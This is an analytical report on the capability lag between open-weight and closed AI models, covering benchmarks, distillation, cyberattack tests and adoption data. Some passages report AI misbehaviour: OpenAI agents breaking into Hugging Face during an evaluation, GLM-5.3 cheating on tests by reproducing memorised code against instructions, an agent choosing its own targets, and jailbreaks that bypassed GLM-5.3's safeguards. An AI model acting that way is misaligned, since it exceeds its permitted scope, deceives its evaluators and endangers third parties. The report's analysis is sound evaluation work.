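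On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper placed the model "3 to 6 months behind" the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, which adds that the gap felt larger to ChinaTalk's writers.

CAISI's method is open to several objections. It gives each field equal weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each among these nine, so half of the weight falls on the three tests where V4 did worst. The formula also assumes that every task is equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, whereas Epoch estimates this separately for each benchmark. CAISI also runs every model in the same basic agent software with a fixed token budget, which could lower the scores of models that need more tokens or a more elaborate set-up. It reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified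 are lower than those of other testers.

CAISI addresses some of these points in its reports. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it held budgets and software constant so the models would be comparable. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running V4 properly. It chose the simple formula because the formula predicted results well. CAISI does not justify how it weighted the benchmarks, and giving less weight to hacking and abstract reasoning would probably have produced a shorter lag.

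The lag was shorter in CAISI's next test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months. Both results fall within the range of four to eight months that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on other groups' data.

### Why the estimates disagree

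The same model can look nearly level or half a year behind, depending on the index. In July 2026 scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that is separate from the Progress Index, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. GLM-5.2, which CAISI put six months behind, was only 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index, according to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

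At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese labs are good at, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and ECI as a measure of general ability. Kimi K3 shows the difference. It was among the best models at writing web pages and at speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, but on Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

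Measurements of the gap also differ depending on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight at least partly private. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

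The likely explanation is that questions from public tests leak into training data, or that developers deliberately train on similar tasks. Epoch suspects the same of open-weight models. CAISI's results fit this pattern, since two of V4's worst scores were on the unpublished PortBench and on a part of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. The LessWrong post argues that the gap on real work is wider still, because labs with many paying customers learn from more varied use.

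The difference may be smaller than it looks. People who run private tests often rent open-weight models from outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions, and a faulty installation can lower the models' scores without anyone noticing. The post also mentions that OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material and that closed labs may have seen ARC questions through their own services, both of which would inflate the closed models' scores. Some private tests show hardly any gap. Vals AI writes its own confidential tests in law, finance, tax, healthcare and coding and runs every model the same way. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* reports that Kimi K3 came third in Vals AI's overall ranking, behind two Claude models.

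Results also depend on the effort testers put into an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. Scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics. CAISI also tested the closed models with some of their safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it makes the closed models look stronger than the versions most customers can buy.

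SemiAnalysis objects to measuring the gap over several years with a fixed set of tests, because developers design each benchmark to distinguish the models of its time, and it stops being informative once labs train for it. The firm instead divides the field into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open-weight models took in each era to match the first leading closed model. In the reasoning era they took about 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an improved DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

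This trend rests on three points, and the last depends on which model is taken to have begun the agent era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's tests, and open-weight models needed six months to match it, which is well short of halving the previous gap. The LessWrong analysis finds the opposite trend, with the gap smallest around the release of the original DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and growing since. It counts R1 as crossing several of o1-preview's thresholds after 4.3 months, while SemiAnalysis considered R1 still 12 points short and did not count o1-preview as matched until May. Whether the gap has been growing or shrinking therefore depends partly on what counts as catching up with a single model.

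Extrapolating any of these trends is risky. In *Prediction*, Doubleword, a company that sells AI services, extended the Intelligence Index trend in June 2026 and projected that the gap would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Across 18 separate benchmarks, however, the company found that the gap was holding steady at just under five months. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's index.

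In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) doubts that any one number for the gap is informative. He wrote in April 2026 that the tasks the industry cares about change every 12 to 18 months, and that closed labs were moving into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where good tests barely exist and the training data is private. He expects open models to struggle most in those fields, and an average over well-tested fields would miss that. Gaps already differ between tasks that do have tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in hacking.

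### Models that labs keep to themselves

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. A lab finishes a model well before selling it, and it may never sell its best one. Epoch gives this as a reason its estimate could be too low. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training ended.

Anthropic's 2026 models give a rough estimate of how much the gap grows when it is measured from internal use instead of public release. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, selected organisations got access in April, and the similar Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic had reached Ergo's level 282 days before December 3, and the best American open-weight model was about nine months behind instead of six. scaling01 cautions that nobody outside the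 company knows whether the February version was the same model.

Chinese labs also finish their models before releasing them, so a correction that treats both sides equally would add only the extra time American labs wait. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing accounts for about a month.

Such waits may be getting longer. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. If the labs did, open-weight models would appear to catch up because the best public models had stopped improving, even as the true gap grew. scaling01 suspected in July that this explained much of Kimi K3's success, and predicted that talk of catching up would end once models such as Fable 5.1 were on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Kimi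 K3.1 Pro matched its score on Raschka's index nine weeks later. Holding models back may explain part of the summer's narrowing, but it can't explain why K3.1 Pro matched a model that was already public.

A company choosing a supplier can ignore the labs' internal models because it cannot buy them. The US government, however, might get access to them, and the labs can use them for research. For the frontier claim, the lag measured between public models therefore understates the American advantage by an unknown amount.

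### Why the gap has stayed at a few months

The closed labs' most obvious advantage is computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Most of a lab's computing goes into experiments, so having less of it limits how many ideas a lab can try as well as how large a model it can train.

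According to Epoch's database, training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a seventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If CAISI is right that the two models are about equally capable, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level eight months later with far less computation. Ho considers what could explain such a reduction.

One possibility is that the poorer labs have better ideas. DeepSeek has invented widely used techniques, and labs with fewer resources have to use them efficiently. But Ho doubts that the poorer labs have the advantage overall, because the richer ones can test more ideas and hire the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

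Copying more clearly helps labs that are behind. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several labs built their own within months, some with much less computing power. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving theirs. American labs can also read what Chinese labs publish.

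Ho thinks distillation is the most convincing explanation for how poorer labs keep up. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1, the models reached science scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much initial training, and mathematics scores that would have taken a hundred times as much or more. Such large differences between subjects make it hard to generalise from a single test. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size on a range of benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training text. Overall, Ho guesses that distillation cuts the computing a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

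Developers can obtain enough data for distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. But a small model's size limits how much it can learn. On the science test GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is one reason for that model's weaker results in hacking.

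Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook how labs now train their models. Much of a model's skill at coding and agent work comes from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks in a simulated environment and learns from whether it succeeds. The leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and trailing labs, many of them Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. If he is right, the trailing labs would stay a few months behind even if they never trained on Claude's answers. Ho agrees that distillation cannot replace this kind of training.

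No one has measured how much each of these contributes to a leading Chinese model. scaling01 noticed that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since the autumn of 2025. Large-scale distillation might produce that pattern, but scaling01 calls the comparison a poor way to estimate it. Catching up may be easier than leading, and the index tests skills that are easy to train for. The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro gives Lambert's view some support. Moonshot put it on sale 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, which left little time to build it on Fable 5.1's answers, though Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models or added some of Fable 5.1's answers late in training.

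Ho does not expect the gap to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres on a vast scale while Chinese labs are short of chips. AI that speeds up AI research could widen it. He thinks the gap in the longer run depends on whether China can make or obtain enough chips, and on which labs continue to publish their weights.

### What a lag of a few months implies

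Closed models still led on nearly every general measure in December 2026, as they had since 2023, which supports the premise of the frontier claim. An exception is SemiAnalysis's set of agent tests, on which Kimi K3 may have beaten Fable 5, though the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. On Raschka's index, closed models led the best open-weight model by about three months, not counting unreleased models. Benchmarks do not measure whether anyone could use such a lead decisively before open models caught up.

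The lag is even less informative about the adoption claim. A tax office that wants to sort letters needs a model with a certain level of ability, and that level does not rise when Anthropic releases a better model. Once an open-weight model passes it, the office can ignore the gap. Mozilla's figures suggest that, on its measure, closed models had an advantage only in a narrow range of software tasks, those that take a person between eight and about twelve hours. Both kinds of model could handle shorter tasks, and neither could reliably handle longer ones. However, that range moves towards longer and more valuable work with each generation.

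A short lag between open and closed models matters to the view that open-weight models shape geopolitics, because it means a government with enough chips can run a model nearly as capable as the best public models of a few months earlier. This does not mean that governments do so, or that China gains influence when they do.

The lag matters most where two sides use their models directly against each other. Someone defending a network has to cope with the best attacker, so being a few months behind could decide the outcome, whereas a clinic is no worse off if the clinic next door has a better model.

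## Tests of cyberattack capability

Testers can measure hacking better than any other ability that matters to armed forces. Intelligence services break into networks to spy and to sabotage. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, but a model's advice on tactics is hard to score. Testers can also have open-weight and closed models take turns attacking a fake network without hurting anyone. On the tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which go back to 2023, the most capable models have consistently been closed.

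Most of these tests concern vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, and exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. Building a working exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw, and much of the alarm in 2026 was about models that could do both.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, before Moonshot published the model's weights. They updated their results on August 12.

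The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and records how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. Kimi K3 reached the highest level of severity, where the attacker can run any program on the target, on none of the 41 tasks. This suggests that its true success rate on such tasks is below about 7%. The leading closed models reached that level on 20 tasks on average. With partial credit the gap was smaller, with K3 scoring 32% and the closed models 76%, according to The Decoder.

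The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading closed models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, so the average number of steps is better evidence.

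Even a 10% success rate could be useful to an attacker. If attempts were independent, seven would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on this network costs $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and early failures on a real network might get the attacker caught. The two institutes concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it access.

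The institutes also ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone.

CAISI ran the closed models without safeguards that a criminal with an ordinary subscription would face, as it did in its other tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. For somebody without special access, a weaker model that complies may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses, so the measured gap is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous in a criminal's hands.

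Distillation may be one reason for K3's weak results. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples. Such filters would protect the closed models' lead only against labs that rely on distillation. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

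### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

On 70 short tasks from AISI, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's published range of four to seven months comes from these two gaps.

The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model in the study. V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks.

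Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, scored the same model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found a longer lag.

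| Tester | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two estimates are only two or three months apart, but the two testers seem to disagree about whether an open-weight model has caught up with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those models appeared in April 2026 and produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Counting back four months from late August leads to the end of April, just after they appeared, while counting back six or seven months leads to the winter before.

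Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has nearly caught up with Anthropic's closed model Mythos in cyberattack capability. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, AsiaOne reports. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but it gains nothing commercially by reporting that a competitor has almost caught up.

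The security firm Irregular found a larger gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, Irregular found GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to. A benchmark built on published flaws may therefore overstate how well a model can exploit new ones, and the same could be true of closed models.

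GLM-5.3 is probably close to the April models at building a single exploit but further behind at completing a long attack. AISI saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2.

### Closed models first: Mythos, Glasswing and cryptography

The history of these abilities supports the frontier claim. The April jump happened in closed models, whose developers could decide who used them.

Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more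 than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos. Opus 4.6 had earlier led to fixes for 22 flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their best hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The US government can add its own limits, and it lifted its June restrictions on Mythos and Fable only after Anthropic added safeguards, SC Media UK reports. While such restrictions last, a government with access could search a rival's software for flaws that the rival is less able to find. Governments rarely disclose such operations, so outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened.

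Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, may become a more important example. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, which they do not consider an immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks and protects codes for the US government, asked them to pause this research, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

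Replacing a cryptographic system across the world takes years, so a state that learned of a serious weakness a few months before everyone else might keep reading other countries' traffic long after the weakness became public. But the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned against assuming that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Because the details are secret, outsiders cannot judge how much of an advantage these findings give the United States.

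### What publication changes

Supporters of the broad view focus more on what happens a few months later, when another lab publishes the weights of a similar model and can no longer withdraw them.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. An AI governance researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and trained the model to refuse malicious ones. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Claude. Users who run the model themselves don't have to install Z.ai's screening, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse the training.

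Publishing a model makes the biggest difference to states and criminal groups that have no leading lab to turn to. The Chinese government does not need publication, because it could ask a Chinese lab for a private copy. Publication therefore narrows the gap between the two leading AI powers and everyone else, which changes relative power even if China gains no influence from it.

Publishing a model's weights may also make it harder to retaliate for cyberattacks. In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that AI makes Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Open weights could add to the problem, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so its use in an attack reveals little about the attacker.

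Defenders can download the same models. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack. According to Axios, it turned to GLM-5.2 after safeguards stopped American closed models from helping. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. For a country or company that Anthropic leaves out of Glasswing, an open-weight model may be the best defensive tool available.

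Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI considers this overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital cannot. Equal access to a model does not help attackers and defenders equally if attackers can act on its results much sooner.

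### Whether defenders have had enough time

The lag is the time defenders have to prepare. If GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos at building exploits, Glasswing's head start lasted a little under five months, from early April to the end of August. Epoch estimates a longer lag, so the head start may not have ended in August.

When a project develops its software in public, a security fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users have installed the fix. Writing an exploit from that information used to require scarce experts. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written exploits for six Firefox releases, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

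Closed models can also turn software fixes into exploits. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This test and the GLM-5.3 test differ too much to show which model is better. But Anthropic can refuse to let a stranger use Mythos for this purpose, while Z.ai cannot withdraw GLM-5.3 from people who have already downloaded it.

This limits what Glasswing could achieve, because every flaw that defenders repair in public code gives attackers another fix to study. The programme therefore helps people who update quickly but may expose those who don't. Firefox users who installed the 271 fixes were safe from those flaws months before GLM-5.3 existed. A hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it, so even seven months would not be enough, let alone four.

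Ordinary precautions still stop some attacks. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the recovered log of an AI agent that chose its own targets and launched exploits after a single human instruction, but was stopped by properly configured systems.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, makes the broadest claim about real attacks with open-weight models. In Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the firm says that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for writing malicious software. It could not always tell which model the groups used, but DeepSeek's models are popular with them because they perform well and are easy to customise. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, and the firm can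 count only the attacks it detects.

If TeamT5 is right, experienced hackers used fairly basic AI to do more of what they already knew how to do, which counts against the frontier claim. A state with skilled people may gain more from a cheap model it can adapt than from a slightly better one that refuses its requests.

The most detailed case is an attack on Taiwan's government that the Israeli firm Dream described in August 2026. The attackers took more than 2,500 personnel records, then scanned suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Dream called the operation "near-autonomous" but noted that people had done a lot of work to adjust the system.

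Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but did not publicly blame a state. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the evidence points to a Chinese-speaking operator, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has formally confirmed who it was.

The case is also weaker evidence about open-weight models than the headlines suggest. CyberScoop writes that the hackers used open-source models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, software that lets a model plan and use tools. These frameworks can also run closed models, so without knowing which model the hackers used, nobody can tell whether published weights made the attack possible.

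Closed models have caused serious incidents too. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported stopping a cyber espionage campaign carried out largely by AI, although people still did a good deal of the work. The break-in at Hugging Face involved closed models and no human attacker.

Counting the known cases would not show which kind of model is more dangerous. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign and cut off the attackers because they were using its service. Dream learned of the Taiwan operation from an archive of nearly 1,400 files that it found online. If the attackers had run a downloaded model and left no such archive, there might have been no report. Misuse of open-weight models is therefore probably more common than the public record suggests. Hackers' discussions give some indication of their interest. By June they were already discussing on Russian-language forums how easily they could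 get around GLM-5.2's restrictions, a security consultant says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

The TeamT5 and Dream findings appeared before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If the attackers used open-weight models, then models much less capable than Mythos were already useful to hackers. The attacks cannot show whether Glasswing gave defenders enough time, because no open-weight model close to Mythos in capability was available when they happened.

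## Records of use: downloads, derived models and tokens

Ordinary use of open-weight models leaves more evidence than misuse does. Hugging Face counts downloads, developers publish the models they adapt, scientists name the models they use, and hosting companies count tokens. All these records show Chinese models spreading fast in 2025 and 2026. They contain less information about who the users are, and they leave out most private use.

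### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most careful count of downloads. It tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 and sorts them by where their developers are headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

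Alibaba accounts for most of the Chinese total. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, while all other Chinese developers together had about 210 million, less than a third of the American figure.

Most downloads are also of small models. About three quarters were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which run on an ordinary laptop. In May 2026 the most downloaded model on Lambert and Brand's lists was a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters that handles images as well as text. It had 207 million downloads, while Moonshot's far more capable Kimi K2.5 had under 12 million. Among models with more than 100 billion parameters, the most downloaded was an American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 38 million. China's lead in downloads is therefore poor evidence about the near-frontier models that worry people who study hacking, but better evidence about the cheap tools that,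 on Ding's theory, spread AI through an economy.

A download is a weak sign of use. Hugging Face records one whenever a computer requests a model's files, even if nobody runs the model. Many software teams test their code automatically on a fresh machine, which fetches the model again each time. A team whose system did this 50 times a day would add about 18,000 downloads a year. A ministry that fetched a model once and copied it to a thousand servers would add only one. Automated tests inflate the figures for small models most, because teams mostly test with small models, which load quickly. Private copies aren't counted, so the figures also understate the large installations that matter more to governments.

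Hugging Face's download totals leave out some use, because people can get models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, and cloud companies keep their own copies for customers. The totals also don't show where downloaders live, so an unknown part of the demand for Chinese models comes from China.

The existence of a Chinese lead in downloads is more certain than its size. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later data. The gap between Chinese and American models grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, so nearly all of it built up in the unfiltered period. They argue that the trend is real because all their other records of use show it too. Those records match the download data for countries but not for individual developers. Xiaomi's models, for example, briefly processed more than a quarter of open-model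 tokens on one platform without being downloaded much.

China's industry ministry has a much higher count, more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models by July 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Qwen was getting about 150 million downloads a month in February, so four more months at that pace would have added only 600 million to Lambert and Brand's total. The ministry may have included other websites, image models or adapted versions, but Ma does not explain what it counted.

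### Derived models

A derived model is stronger evidence of use than a download because making one takes work. Lambert and Brand count derived models that have had more than five downloads and whose publishers name the original model on Hugging Face. Developers built 10% of new derived models on Chinese originals in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen's share alone was 69%. The count misses models that companies keep private, and a single enthusiast can publish dozens. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam.

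In a study by the business professor Choi Seong-jin, the private think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 derived models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that 49.3% of them were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American models and 14.9% on Korean models. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Qwen was the base for 864 of the models. DeepSeek, though well known in Korea, was the base for only 19, according to *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중* (이, 2026).

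The study found much less Chinese AI outside Hugging Face. No Chinese service was among the ten most popular chatbot apps in Korea in July, and the public code of 36 major Korean companies did not mention Chinese models. *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* (李 and 唐, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the same study, adds that none of 102 companies surveyed said they used Chinese AI services. But 14 of 57 individual developers had Chinese models in their public code.

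Lee (2026) calls the 1,845 models "services" in the headline, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, which is too strong because a model on Hugging Face may be a student's experiment that nobody ever sold. Liu Shaoshan, who works at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, made a similar point to 李 and 唐, saying that the figure does not mean half of Korean companies have put Chinese AI into their commercial systems. The company figures, however, could understate the use of Chinese models. A firm may not know that its supplier's product runs on Qwen, or may prefer not to say so, and public code shows only what a company chooses to publish.

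Taken at face value, the Korean results fit the adoption claim fairly well. Individual developers build on Chinese models, and an official at a Korean startup told Moon that the startup mainly uses Qwen and DeepSeek for its busiest services. Big companies show no sign of using them.

The results also show that China's position depends heavily on a single company. About 95% of the Korean models with a Chinese base were built on Qwen. Choi warns that developers could suffer if a foreign supplier changed its licence or stopped publishing new versions, as Llama's users did.

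### Models named in scientific papers

Automated downloads cannot distort a count of scientific papers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Software separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and in testing it was right about 89% of the time. It also excluded statements about using AI to polish the text.

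Papers that rely on a single family of models are the best evidence of which models scientists prefer, because papers that compare many models include the popular ones regardless of preference. Open-weight models appeared in 44% of these papers in the first half of 2026. By then, GPT's share had fallen to 44% from 81% in 2023, and Qwen's had risen to 22%. Llama's share fell between 2025 and 2026, so scientists were not simply turning to open-weight models in general.

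Unlike the global download count, this study also separates Chinese users from foreign ones. After adjusting for date and field, it estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023. Chinese models are therefore much more popular at home than abroad, but they have also gained a foreign following in three years. The study is an example of this foreign use, because Zackary Okun Dunivin, who wrote it, works at the University of Stuttgart and used DeepSeek V4 Flash to label passages of text for the analysis.

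The national figures are less reliable than the overall ones. Dunivin could find an author's country for 77% of single-family papers with a known type of model, but for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Among papers with a known country, the open-weight share in 2026 was 36%, compared with 44% overall. The missing papers could therefore raise the Chinese figure, the foreign figure or both. Publication also takes months, so models released in 2026 hardly appear yet.

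### Tokens on OpenRouter

Token counts are a closer measure of how much people use a model. The most widely quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American company that gives developers access to models from dozens of labs through one account and passes each request to a host.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of tokens on the platform in the week of December 1, 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Over the same period, the platform's weekly total grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

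Chinese media regularly publish OpenRouter figures by country. In the week of August 3, Chinese models accounted for 34.25 trillion tokens and American ones for 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives figures for September, Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) for October, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* for November.

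| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models (trillion tokens) | All of OpenRouter (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3–9 | 34.25 | 9.17 | – |
| September 7–13 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 |
| October 5–11 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 172 |
| November 16–22 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 |

The two national figures add up to much less than the total, and no other country's models are popular enough to account for the difference. The figures seem to cover only the top-ranked models, which in November were six Chinese and three American models that together handled about 62% of the tokens. The Chinese share of all tokens that week was therefore between 53% and 91%, depending on who made the remaining models. Chinese models clearly led, but the ratio of nearly six to one between the two national figures may not hold for the whole platform.

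Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because software agents resend their earlier instructions and results to the model at every step. In October the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person. By November agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made only 21% of its requests. If developers give long, repetitive jobs to the cheapest models, token counts will overstate how much those models contribute.

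The bigger problem is that OpenRouter handles only part of the market. SemiAnalysis reported in August that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The leading Chinese and American models on OpenRouter together processed about that many, 43 trillion, in the whole week of August 3.

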